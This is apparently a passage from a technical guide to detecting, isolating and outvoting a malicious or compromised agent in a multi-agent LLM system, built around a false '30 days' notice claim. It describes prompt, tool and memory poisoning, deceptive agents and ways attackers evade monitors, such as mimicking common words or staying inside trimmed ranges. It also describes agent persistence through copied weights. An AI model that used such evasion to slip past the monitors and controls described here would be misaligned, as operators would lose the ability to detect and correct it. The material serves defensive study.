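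A program should score the answers, because people are poor at this task. In *RogueAI* (2026), players questioned two agents, knowing that one had permission to deceive. They picked the right one 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple rule based on signs such as short, hedged and unhelpful answers reached 75.6%. That rule would work better on a member that becomes evasive under questioning than on one that lies fluently.

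Conversation can also help identify a member. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) develops ways to identify which of several candidate models is behind an interface, and to tell whether two transcripts come from the same model with the same system prompt. The company could use these to check whether a supplier has replaced D, or whether D and E are the same agent under two names, though neither result would show that D is malicious.

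The signals available depend on who runs each member.

| Signal | Open model run by the company | Another company's model, with the company's own prompt and tools | Complete agent run by another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and who supports whom | Yes | Yes | Yes, for messages that pass through the company's system |
| Prompt, memory and tool outputs | Yes | Yes, except any hidden instructions from the supplier | Only what the supplier reveals |
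| Activations, for AcMAS and collusion probes | Yes | No | No |
| Answers to decoys and evolved questions | Yes | Yes | Yes, although the supplier may notice the test |
| Change of model or agent | Yes, by checking the model's files | Partly, from conversation | Partly, from conversation |
| Repair through activations | Yes | No | No |

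## Isolating a member and restoring the system

The company has suspended D for seven days. A suspension can take several forms, which differ in what D can still do and in how much the company loses if D is honest. In the table, masking and replacement also include cutting all of D's edges.

| Action | What the company does | What D can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a message | Checks D's message before C receives it | Everything except that message |
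| Cut outgoing edges | Stops delivering D's messages | The vote, and anything its tools can reach, using what it reads from C |
| Cut all edges | Also stops sending messages to D | The vote and anything its tools can reach |
| Mask the output | Also leaves D's answer out of the result | Anything its tools can reach |
| Replace the member | Shuts D down and puts another member in its place | Nothing new, but what D has already written remains |

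Cutting edges does not remove D's vote. If the company cuts D's edges after round one, C reads only B's reply and stays at 90, so 90 wins by three votes to one. If it waits until after round two, C has already switched and the vote is tied. 90 then wins two to one if the company masks D's answer, and three to none if it also has C answer again without D's message.

The company has fewer options when members don't exchange messages. A router has no edges between members, so the company removes D from the list of models the router can choose. With logit averaging, the company drops D's probabilities and averages the rest. A merged model already contains D's parameters, so the company has to merge again without them.

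Wang and colleagues also suggest two milder responses for G-Safeguard: passing a flagged member's text through a content filter, or warning the user. A content filter would leave "30 days" unchanged, but a warning could lead the user to open the contract. INFA-GUARD replaces a flagged attacker immediately, while AcMAS avoids isolation by correcting the member's activations.

### What the pruning rules cut

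Let $F^{(t)}$ be the set of members that the detector flags after round $t$, and let $e_{i\to j}$ be the edge that carries messages from member $i$ to member $j$. G-Safeguard changes the next round's edges as follows:

$$\mathcal{E}^{(t+1)} \leftarrow \mathcal{E}^{(t+1)} \setminus \left\{e_{i\to j} : i \in F^{(t)}\right\}.$$

Isolation removes every edge that starts at a flagged member. If the system flags D, $M_{CD}$ becomes 0 and C stops receiving D's messages, but $M_{DC}$ stays at 1 and D still receives C's.

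As written, the formula cuts a flagged member's edges only for the next round. If the detector flags D after round one but not after round two, D gets its edges back for round three. The detector scores everything D has written so far, so the first lie still counts against D, but the formula does not make the cut permanent.

Miao and colleagues describe BlindGuard's method as "bidirectional edge pruning" and write that it removes edges both to and from the flagged members. Their formula is

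$$\mathcal{E}^{(+)} = \left\{e_{ij} \in \mathcal{E}^{(t)} : v_i \notin F^{(t)}\right\}.$$

BlindGuard checks only one end of each edge. In the equation that follows this check in the paper, member $j$ reads member $i$'s reply if $e_{ij}$ remains, so $i$ is the sender and BlindGuard cuts only outgoing edges, as G-Safeguard does. Earlier in the paper, however, the same symbol is defined with $i$ as the receiver. The defense needs to stop D from writing, but a programmer who followed the earlier definition would only stop it from reading.

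A true two-way cut keeps an edge only if neither end is flagged. Shi and colleagues give this version when they describe how existing defenses isolate members:

$$\mathcal{E}' = \left\{e_{i\to j} \in \mathcal{E} : i \notin F \text{ and } j \notin F\right\}.$$

The better version depends on why D was wrong. If D misread the contract, C's messages may lead it to correct itself, and the company can observe the correction. If D is compromised and can send email, it may send everything it reads outside the company. A sensible default is to leave D's incoming edges open only when it has no tools that reach outside the company and the conversation contains nothing confidential.

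### Honest members behind an isolated one

Isolating a member also stops it from passing on other members' messages. If the company isolates one member of a group of eight, the remaining seven form 21 pairs. The table shows how many of those pairs can still exchange information, directly or through other members, given enough rounds.

| Topology | Isolated member | Pairs still connected |
|---|---|---|
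| Chain | At the end | 21 of 21 |
| Chain | Fourth from one end | 9 of 21 |
| Star | An outer member | 21 of 21 |
| Star | The hub | 0 of 21 |
| Ring | Any | 21 of 21 |

In the chain, isolating the member leaves a group of three and a group of four. If the only member that has read the notice clause is among the three, information about the clause can't reach the other four. In the star, isolating the hub leaves the other seven members unable to exchange messages, so each answers separately. These losses are the same whether the company cuts only the isolated member's outgoing edges or all of its edges, because either way it can no longer relay anything.

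One remedy is to connect the isolated member's neighbors to each other. In the contract example, this could backfire if a detector mistakenly flags C. Cutting off C removes D's only route to the others, and a new link between B and D would let the false claim reach B directly. The company should therefore check both neighbors before connecting them. A ring needs no new link because cutting any one member leaves the rest connected, although messages may take more rounds to arrive.

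The published success rates don't measure this loss. BlindGuard reduced the success rate of prompt attacks on CSQA from 50.3% to 22.0% in a star and from 42.0% to 30.0% in a random graph. The better result in the star partly reflects better detection there, with an AUROC of 85.8% versus 75.1%. It may also reflect the small number of paths through a star, because each cut blocks more claims, both false and true.

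### Checking a message before delivery

Isolating a member does not retract what it has already sent. In an example from Shi and colleagues, an agent leaks private data through a tool call, and isolating the agent afterward does not recover the data. Their system, SAIGuard, therefore estimates the effect of a message before it reaches a recipient.

The method starts with a vector for each member that describes its role, memory, tools and history. It attaches an embedding of the new message to the receiver's vector and zeros to the other members' vectors. A graph neural network then passes the vectors along the edges and pools the results into a single vector for the whole system. Each layer of the network represents one round of conversation. A decoder trained only on clean runs tries to reconstruct these states. If the message would push the system into an unfamiliar state, the reconstruction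 error should be large.

The threshold comes from the errors on clean runs. If $m$ is their median and MAD is the median distance from $m$, then

$$\tau = m + k \times 1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}.$$

Suppose five clean runs give errors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.9. The median is 1.2 and the distances from it are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.7, so MAD is 0.1. With $k$ at 3, the threshold is about 1.64. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean would be about 2.2, because the error of 1.9 raises both the mean and the standard deviation. The median-based threshold is stricter because the outlier doesn't raise it, but it would also flag the clean run with the error of 1.9. In the tests, detection was most stable with $k$ between 2 and 4.

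SAIGuard flags a message if the error for the whole system or for any one member exceeds its threshold. With eight members, that makes nine comparisons. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, each comparison would give a false alarm about 0.13% of the time, and a clean message would have about a 1.2% chance of being flagged. Squared errors usually have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, so the company should expect more false alarms than this.

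SAIGuard's response depends on the source of the problem. It blocks malicious messages that come from outside the system. If someone has altered a message between two honest members, it discards the message and prompts the sender to write it again. This deals with the compromised channel between B and C described at the start, where isolating B would have been a mistake.

Shi and colleagues tested groups of eight GPT-4o-mini agents with three attacks in each. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over four topologies.

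| Attack | No defense | G-Safeguard | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (GSM8K) | 19.3 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| Tool | 54.1 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 9.6 |
| Memory | 51.2 | 39.7 | 39.0 | 3.4 |
| Altered messages (MMLU) | 14.0 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Across the four attacks, SAIGuard lowered the average rate from 34.62% to 5.37% and raised accuracy from 63.8% to 89.8%, compared with an accuracy of 80.1% for XG-Guard. Most of its lead comes from tool and memory attacks. The older methods' results on memory attacks are close to 37.5%, the share of members under attack, so much of what remains may be the attacked members' own wrong answers, which cutting edges cannot change. SAIGuard stops the poisoned text from reaching the members, so the comparison is partly between prevention and containment.

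The simulation accounts for a modest part of the result. On the memory attack, the F1 score for identifying dangerous messages was 98.7% with the full system and 96.0% without the simulation.

SAIGuard suits attacks that arrive in a message. If D learned to lie during training, nothing malicious enters from outside, and asking D to rewrite its message only gives it another chance to lie. The company could allow one rewrite, then drop the message and start an investigation if the second version also fails the check. SAIGuard also needs each member's role, memory and history, which a supplier that runs a complete agent may not reveal.

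### Choosing edges by risk

If D lies only to C, D doesn't need to be isolated from everyone. *TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph network that follows the conversation over time to score each member's "node risk entropy" and each channel's "edge attack conductivity". The system then cuts the riskiest channels and isolates whole communities of compromised members.

After round two of the contract example, C and D would be a natural community to isolate. Cutting the edges between B and C in both directions protects A and B, but it leaves D as C's only source of messages, so C has less chance to recover if it was only infected. The company would do better to cut the edges from C to B and from D to C, and keep the one from B to C.

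TopoSHIELD lowered toxicity by 58% on GPT-4o and kept the success rate above 90%. This result is weaker evidence of how well it handles false facts, because honest agents in Yu and colleagues' experiments mostly resisted harmful text but accepted factual errors. The company would therefore have to test TopoSHIELD separately on claims like "30 days."

### Scoring members backward from the answer

*Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each member contributed to the final answer. As in GUARDIAN and PropGuard, the graph has a separate node for each member in each round. A language model outside the group compares every message with the receiver's next reply and scores the edge $g_{ij}$ as 1 if the receiver agreed, −1 if it disagreed and 0 if it did neither.

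In the last round, a member scores 1 if its answer matches the final one and −1 if it does not. The system then works backward:

$$\mathrm{Score}(i) = \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_j g_{ij}\,\mathrm{Score}(j),$$

where $j$ runs over the $k_i$ nodes that received $i$'s message. A member's total is its average over the rounds. The system flags a member if its total differs from the others' by at least 1.5 on average, and stops delivering its messages.

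The table applies this to two versions of the two-round contract example. In the first, C ignores D and the final answer is 90. In the second, C switches to 30 and the system takes D's answer because D speaks last.

| Member | Total if C ignores D | Total if C believes D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 |
| B | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 1 |
| D's average distance from the others | 2.0 | 1.67 |

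The system flags D both times, first because the others rejected its claim and then because its claim won. No other member's distance exceeds 1.0. The calculation never uses the correct notice period, so if the amendment were real and only D had found it, D would get the same totals and the same treatment.

The threshold also limits how many attackers the method can find. Totals range from −1 to 1. If three attackers in a group of eight all have totals of −1 and the five honest members all have totals of 1, each attacker's average distance from the other seven members is 10/7, or 1.43. The system would flag nobody, even though the two groups are as far apart as the range allows. The standard setting in the BlindGuard and SAIGuard tests is three attackers among eight agents, whereas Wu and colleagues' default attack manipulated one agent.

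The experiment tested two GPT-4o systems on 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. One system had five equal agents, and the other added two reviewers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| System | No attack | Attack, no defense | G-Safeguard | Node evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal agents | 89 | 76 | 85 | 86 |
| Five agents and two reviewers | 88 | 79 | 86 | 87 |

Node evaluation's one-point lead over G-Safeguard is smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points. The lead was larger when the attacker copied another agent's reply and changed a detail, with accuracies of 90% and 86% for node evaluation and 81% and 80% for G-Safeguard. This fits the difference between the methods, since a copied reply has almost the same embedding as the original, but the other members' reactions can still reveal it. Node evaluation also did better when the researchers kept changing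 the graph and the agents under attack, with accuracies of 88% and 85% against 83% and 81%.

When the researchers removed the backward pass and instead flagged the agent whose neighbors gave it the lowest average score, the detection rates fell from 92% to 86% and from 93% to 85%.

Wu and colleagues report that when the method misses the attacker, it tends to flag the members most affected by the attack. Isolating an infected member for a few rounds is acceptable because it can still protect the rest, but this does not justify removing the member permanently.

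Because the scores start from the final answer, the company learns which member to isolate only after the group has answered. It would then have to ask the question again without D's messages or apply the result to the next question. The outside model must also judge each message separately, which means 56 judgments per round for eight members that all exchange messages with one another.

The paper's introduction presents restoring edges as part of the method, but the published procedure has no rule for when to restore an edge, and no experiment tests restoration on its own. The company therefore has to write its own rule for readmitting members. The more often it isolates members by mistake, the more often it will need that rule.

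### How often the company would isolate an honest member

Suppose a detector flags an honest member 5% of the time it checks one. Eight honest members and three rounds make 24 checks. If the errors are independent, the chance that the company isolates at least one honest member in a single conversation is

$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 0.71.$$

Keeping this chance below 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% per check. None of the detectors in the earlier sections has shown a rate that low. A system that always flags the three highest-scoring members, as BlindGuard did in its main tests, isolates honest members in every conversation without an attack.

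False alarms are unlikely to be fully independent, because a member with an unusual style can set off the detector every time. If each member's result were the same in all three rounds, there would be only eight independent checks, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%. Fewer conversations would then be affected, but the same members would be wrongly flagged each time.

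The simplest protection is to wait for a second alarm. The table assumes independent errors and a detector that flags a compromised member 90% of the time.

| Isolate after | At least one of eight honest members isolated | A compromised member isolated by round three | Earliest cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first alarm | 71% | 99.9% | After round one |
| Two alarms in a row | 3.8% | 89% | After round two |
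| Any two alarms in three rounds | 5.7% | 97% | After round two |

Waiting for any two alarms removes most of the mistakes and misses few attackers, but it adds a round of delay, in which C would read D's message and change its answer. The company can prevent this by holding D's messages after the first alarm and cutting D's edges after the second. A false first alarm then delays only one message.

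If a detector tends to repeat its errors, a second alarm from it adds little evidence. Confirmation should come from a different kind of evidence, such as the tool log or a new answer with the contract attached.

Each action also needs its own threshold, given by the rule $a/(a+b)$ from the adjudication step. If missing an attack is 99 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, the company should hold a message once the probability of an attack reaches 1%. If missing an attack is four times as harmful as losing a member for the rest of the conversation, the company should wait until that probability reaches 20% before cutting the member's edges.

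The company can estimate $a$, the harm done by acting against an honest member, by running its 200 test questions with each honest member removed in turn. If the joint score falls from 80% to 79% without A but to 71% without B, cutting off B by mistake does much more harm, and the company should require stronger evidence before removing B.

### Letting a member back in

The detector above can keep checking a suspended member's answers while nobody else receives them. An honest member has an 86% chance of passing three independent checks in a row, and a member that keeps attacking has a 0.1% chance. A member that behaves well until it returns can also pass, so when the evidence points to a compromise, the company must find and remove the cause, such as the instruction in D's memory, before restoring the member.

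If D turns out to have made an honest mistake, the company could first restore D's vote on subjects where the lawyers will check the answer anyway, then deliver D's messages after a check, and finally deliver them without one. In a chain, it matters which member receives D's messages first, because only a member with another source can compare the two. C can do this because it also receives messages from B.

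If the investigation is inconclusive, the suspension should expire as planned. Otherwise, false alarms will permanently remove honest members one by one. At one wrongful removal every 50 conversations, a pool of eight honest members would be empty after about 400 conversations.

### What the cut leaves behind

Cutting D's edges stops new messages, but earlier ones may already be in other members' contexts, in shared memory and in files. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, by Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes a progression from bad messages to bad agents to bad shared state. They point out that undoing the damage is much harder with several agents than with one, because each may have stored or passed on what it read. An attacker can also use a poisoned memory entry after the member that wrote it has been removed.

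| What remains | Example | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Another member's context | C's conversation still contains "30 days" | Rerun C from its last reply before D's message |
| Shared memory | A note that this supplier requires 30 days' notice | Delete the note and everything derived from it, or restore an earlier copy |
| Shared files | A draft termination letter with the wrong date | Write it again from the contract |
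| Completed actions | A calendar reminder, or an email to the supplier | Correct the reminder and tell the supplier |
| Credentials | D's access token for the contract archive | Revoke it, along with any others that D could read |

Suppose the company saved a copy of the shared memory at 9:00, D wrote its first false note at 9:10, and someone discovered it at 15:00. Members added 40 entries in between, of which 12 came from D or relied on something D had written. Restoring the 9:00 copy removes all 12 but also loses 28 good entries. Deleting only the 12 keeps the good ones, but this works only if every entry includes a record of who wrote it and what it was based on. The software should record this when the entry is written, because links inferred afterward can be wrong. If the records are incomplete, the company should restore the copy and add back the entries it can verify.

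Separating the memory beforehand makes this easier. If each member can write only to its own section, and the others can see an entry only after it has been checked, then removing D's section deals with most of the problem. Jing and colleagues suggest that dividing memory and privileges in this way may be a more lasting defense than filtering prompts.

The main official guidance on this kind of recovery is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA. Its ten voluntary practices cover preventing, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with highly capable AI agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes it as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance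 for the closed environments in which developers test models. It is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate such agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them.

The document only partly covers compromised members, because it deals with agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take. A footnote classifies actions caused by prompt injection or an intentionally backdoored model as instructed, so they do not count as the primary cause of such an incident. It would be a "control incident" in the agencies' sense if D started sending contracts to outsiders on its own, but not if an attacker put the false notice period in D's prompt.

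The preparations are useful in either case. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving each agent only the access its task requires, managing credentials and keeping clean baselines for recovery. Where possible, agents should run on single-use infrastructure and communicate only through intended channels. Operators should also identify the ways an agent could persist, such as by copying a model's weights or running a model where nobody monitors it. Cutting D's edges in the company's interaction graph is not enough if D can still leave a note for C in a shared folder, which is also an edge even if the graph does not show it.

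The agencies also recommend written responses to defined scenarios, automatic enforcement and regular drills. A drill would show whether the company can revoke D's credentials without locking out A, B and C, and whether anyone knows which files D can change. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns in its AI-IRS framework that failing to grasp the scope of an incident can lead to an excessive, system-wide suspension. If the company cannot tell what D affected, it may have to stop all four members.

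The company should first block D and revoke its credentials, then save the logs, D's memory and the affected files before cleaning anything, because a clean-up can destroy the evidence needed to decide whether D was compromised or mistaken. The agencies list collecting evidence as a separate practice and put verifying and strengthening containment before any return to work. To verify containment, the company could check that D's old token fails, search the memory and shared folders for "30 days," and ask A, B and C the original question in a fresh conversation. If any of them still answers 30, a copy of the claim has survived, and the system should stay closed until someone finds it.

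## Protecting the joint answer when a malicious member remains

Every detector misses some attackers, so the company also needs to combine answers in a way that limits what a missed attacker can do. Averaging token probabilities already provides some protection, because each model has only a fraction of the weight. When members return complete answers, the simplest rule is a majority vote.

### What a majority vote can absorb

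Suppose the company now has seven members and asks each a yes-or-no question: does the contract require 90 days' notice? The members answer separately. Each honest member is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A malicious member knows the right answer and always votes against it. With $h$ honest and $m$ malicious members, the right answer wins with probability

$$\sum_{k > (h+m)/2}^{h} \binom{h}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{\,h-k}.$$

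If all seven members are honest, the vote is right 96.7% of the time. If two are malicious, the vote is right only when at least four of the five honest members are right. The chance that exactly four are right is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 41.0%, and the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%. The vote is therefore right 73.7% of the time, which is worse than asking one honest member, who is right 80% of the time.

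Removing both attackers raises this to 94.2%. But if the company removes two honest members by mistake, the remaining three must all be right to outvote the attackers, and the vote is right only 51.2% of the time. A correct removal therefore raises accuracy by about 20 points, while a wrong one lowers it by about 23. A detector that always removes either both attackers or two honest members has to be right at least 53% of the time to be worth using.

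### When honest members make the same mistakes

Language models often fail on the same questions. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that approved or rejected items such as factual claims and computer programs. The correlation of errors was about 0.6 between open models from different families. The median correlation between repeated samples from one model was 1.00, and a vote among three samples was hardly better than a single one.

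In their model, each member's judgment has a part that all members share, $W$, and a part of its own, $\varepsilon_i$:

$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i.$$

Both parts follow a standard normal distribution, and $\rho$ is the correlation. A member with accuracy $p$ is right when $Z_i$ is at most $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding members averages out the $\varepsilon_i$ but leaves $W$. Even an infinitely large group of honest members therefore has an error rate of

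$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

At 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6, this is about 13.9%, so no number of honest members can raise the vote's accuracy above 86.1%. The table applies the same model to the four groups in the voting example.

| Members | Right, independent errors | Right, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven honest | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| Five honest, two malicious | 73.7% | 73.3% |
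| Five honest | 94.2% | 84.0% |
| Three honest, two malicious | 51.2% | 63.4% |

When members share errors, voting loses most of its benefit, and removing both attackers gains only 11 points. Removing two honest members by mistake also does less harm, because the remaining three are more likely to be right at the same time.

*Odds Law* (2026) explains the limit in another way. Suppose one contract in ten has a confusing clause that lowers each member's accuracy to 35%, while accuracy on the rest is 85%. The average is still 80%. But a very large group would get every confusing contract wrong, so its error rate would approach 10%. The paper also gives an effective group size of

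$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the correlation between votes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors in rough numerical estimates. At that level, 30 estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

Voting on multiple-choice questions works less well when models make the same mistakes, because wrong votes are not split among the options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. An attacker can exploit shared mistakes by voting for the popular wrong answer, which also makes its reply look ordinary to a detector.

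Buying models from different suppliers does not guarantee independent errors. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear link between models being from the same family and sharing errors. The company should therefore choose members by comparing their mistakes on its own 200 test questions.

### Requiring more than a bare majority

The company can also refuse to accept a close result. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) proves that if at most $f$ members are malicious, an answer that leads by more than $f$ votes also leads among the honest members. Removing the malicious members' votes would reduce the lead by at most $f$, so the answer would still be ahead.

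With two attackers among seven members, the company would need a lead of at least three, which means a vote of at least five to two. If errors are independent, the right answer wins by at least that much 32.8% of the time and the wrong answer 5.8% of the time. The other 61.4% of questions go to a lawyer. Accepted answers are right 85% of the time, compared with 73.7% under a bare majority. The remaining errors occur when most of the honest members are wrong.

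Xu, Ounis and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, two of them malicious, on 50 claims about climate. Raising the required lead from one vote to three reduced the share of claims the group decided from 88% to 72%. When the attackers could read the honest replies before answering, the share fell from 92% to 64%. Neither setting produced a result that contradicted the most common honest answer, so the guarantee added by the stricter rule brought no measured improvement.

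They also found a weakness in how their own system broke ties. On one claim, five honest agents voted "insufficient evidence" and three voted "support." Both attackers also voted "support," and a fixed rule broke the five-to-five tie in favor of "support." Requiring a lead of one vote fixed this. The company should send ties to a person, because an attacker who knows the tie-breaking rule needs fewer votes to win.

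When the two possible mistakes have different costs, the company can set a different threshold for approval. Suppose the seven members vote on whether to send a termination letter. Raising the threshold from four votes to five reduces the share of bad letters approved from 26.3% to 5.8%, but also cuts the share of good letters approved from 73.7% to 32.8%. Li and Hai compare thresholds by their expected loss,

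$$(1-A_G)+\kappa A_B,$$

where $A_G$ and $A_B$ are the shares of good and bad items approved, and $\kappa$ is the relative cost of approving a bad item, adjusted for how common bad items are. In this example, five votes are better than four when $\kappa$ is above 2. In Li and Hai's experiments, which had no malicious members, choosing the threshold by cost lowered the loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on a scaled measure. Taking correlated errors into account lowered it further, to 50.77.

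### The Byzantine bound

These voting rules assume that a trusted program collects one answer from each member. Without one, members have to tell each other how they voted, and a malicious member can tell one member "90" and another "30." *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) showed that members who can exchange only unsigned messages are sure to reach agreement only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal. Tolerating $f$ malicious members therefore takes at least $3f+1$ members in total.

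To see why, suppose that in a group of three, D sends a value to B and C, who then compare what they received. B received "90" from D, but C reports that D sent "30." Either C is lying about D's message, or D sent two different values. B must keep 90 if D is honest, and since B cannot tell the two cases apart, it has to keep 90 in both. By the same reasoning, C keeps the 30 it received. If D sent two different values, the two honest members now disagree.

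Adding a fourth member, A, solves the problem. A, B and C each send the other two the value they received from D, and each takes the majority of its three values. If D sent 90 to A and B but 30 to C, all three have two 90s and one 30, so they agree on 90. If C is the malicious member and D sent 90 to everyone, A and B still have two 90s and choose 90.

The bound also depends on how messages travel. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) states that exact agreement requires synchronized rounds, reliable message delivery, and receivers that know who sent each message. If some members can't communicate directly, the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of members whose removal would split it, must also be greater than $2f$. The four-member chain in the contract example has enough members to tolerate one attacker, but removing B alone splits it. A ring has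 a connectivity of 2, which is also too low. Four members that all exchange messages directly meet both the size and connectivity requirements.

The result guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists, but language models told to "reach agreement" may not follow one. It also doesn't ensure that the agreed answer is correct. A group of seven with two attackers meets the bound exactly, yet its vote was right only 73.7% of the time because honest members also make mistakes. On 67% of questions in that example, at least one of the five honest members is wrong, making at least three wrong votes in total.

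If the company's own software collects the answers, no member can report different votes to different peers, so $2f+1$ members are enough for $f+1$ correct votes to outvote $f$ attackers. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) also uses $2f+1$, but justifies it by treating model errors as non-malicious. Having trusted software count the votes is a better justification, because a majority of correct votes then wins even if the other voters are malicious.

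### Discarding extreme values

When the answers are numbers, a program can remove the most extreme ones before averaging. It sorts the $n$ values from $v_{(1)}$ to $v_{(n)}$, drops the $f$ lowest and the $f$ highest, and averages the rest:

$$\bar v = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{i=f+1}^{n-f} v_{(i)}.$$

Suppose seven members estimate the cost of ending the contract early, in thousands of dollars. The honest estimates are 48, 50, 50, 52 and 55, and the attackers answer 0 and 500. The plain average is about 108. Dropping two values from each end leaves 50, 50 and 52, which average 50.7. With at most $f$ attackers, every remaining value lies between the lowest and highest honest estimates, so the attackers cannot move the result outside that range.

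The attackers can still move the joint answer within the range of the honest estimates. If both attackers answer 55, the filter keeps 50, 52 and 55, which average 52.3, compared with 51 for the honest members alone. The filter therefore protects the result best when the honest estimates are close together.

The company should use the median for notice periods, because averaging 90 and 30 would give 60, which nobody proposed. For yes-or-no answers, a filter that removes the same number of values from each end adds nothing to a vote, because it never changes which answer has the majority.

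*When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) describes related methods from distributed training, including Krum, which selects the model update closest to its neighbors. Like detectors that compare replies, these methods can discard an honest specialist. The paper notes that such a specialist may be an outlier because it saw information the others did not.

### Why free text is harder to filter

Paragraphs can't be ordered from lowest to highest the way numbers can. A program can measure how far each paragraph's embedding is from the center of the group, but this distance doesn't reliably identify a malicious member, because honest members explain the same answer in different ways and an attacker can change one important detail and leave the rest alone.

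Xu, Ounis and colleagues tested attackers that gave the same verdict as the honest agents and cited real evidence, but misrepresented what it showed. Some exaggerated its scope, while others replaced the reasoning. In a pilot with ten claims, 10% of honest replies were more than 0.992 radians from the center, while the median distance for the attacks ranged from 0.58 to 0.85 radians across attack types. A distance threshold that kept 90% of the honest replies would therefore also accept most of the attacks.

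On a larger set of 50 claims, a trained text encoder caught only 0–8% of attacks when it was set to flag 5% of honest replies. A much simpler method caught 38–80%. It collected the words that appeared in more than half of the other replies and measured how many of them the new reply shared. Embeddings are designed to ignore differences in wording, which this method measures directly. Its success contradicts the paper's broader claim that no filter can work on such texts. However, an attacker who knows about the method could copy the common words, and Xu, Ounis and colleagues did not test this.

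Limiting what members can write helped more. In a test on eight claims, Xu, Ounis and colleagues compared short explanations with answers of at most six words. With the six-word limit, the honest agents' median distance from the center fell from 0.430 to 0.020 radians, while the attackers' stayed at almost 0.7. A program can simply compare the text of answers this short.

The company could ask each member for the number of days, the clause number and an exact quotation. It would vote on the number of days and have a program check that the quotation appears in the contract. D could then no longer support "30 days" with a paragraph about an amendment that doesn't exist. D could still quote a real but irrelevant clause, so a person should read the winning quotation before the company acts on it.

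### Four experiments that seem to disagree

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of Qwen3 models to agree on a number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer any particular number. In each round, the agents proposed a number, explained their choice and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if, within 50 rounds, all the honest agents ended with the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

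Even without an attacker, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller one, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Telling the larger model that attackers might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Adding one attacker to eight honest agents caused consensus to collapse. Runs usually failed because the agents ran out of time, and rarely because they settled on an invalid result.

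The instructions may have contributed to this. One part of the warned agents' prompt required all agents to propose the same value to win, but another part required only the honest agents to do so. An agent that followed the first instruction would keep waiting for the attacker to agree. Stopping also required votes from two-thirds of the 12 agents in the same round, so with four attackers, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop if the attackers refused.

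Anand and Pappas used a similar game with 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. In the main experiments, before the agents saw the proposals, a program removed the highest and lowest values, as many from each end as there were attackers. The table shows how often all the honest agents ended with the same number across ten runs per setting. Temperature controls how random a model's replies are.

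| Temperature | Two attackers, no filter | Two attackers, filter | Four attackers, no filter | Four attackers, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The filter also worked when it was set for more attackers than were present, which matters because the company would not know how many to expect. When it removed six values from each end, all runs succeeded with zero, two or four attackers. Without an attacker, the filter raised the success rate from 60% to 100%, probably because it gave every agent the same narrow range of values to choose from.

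The test was easier than that of Berdoz and colleagues because the agents did not have to vote to stop, and the final number did not have to be one that an honest agent had started with. The attackers also did not know about the filter and pushed toward the ends of the range, where it removes values. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that attackers who stayed within the honest range could evade the filter.

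The other two experiments used questions with correct answers. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a group can tolerate six malicious members out of seven. Its method gives more weight to members with higher confidence, measured by either asking the member or reading its activations. On ten problems from GSM8K, the joint answer was right 90–100% of the time.

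The six "malicious" members were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo, with the same helpful instructions as the stronger one. In the pilot, 63–71% of all members' initial answers on GSM8K were right. Even if the strong member was always right, the other six must have been right more than half the time. The experiment therefore tests whether a group can benefit from its best member when the others make honest mistakes.

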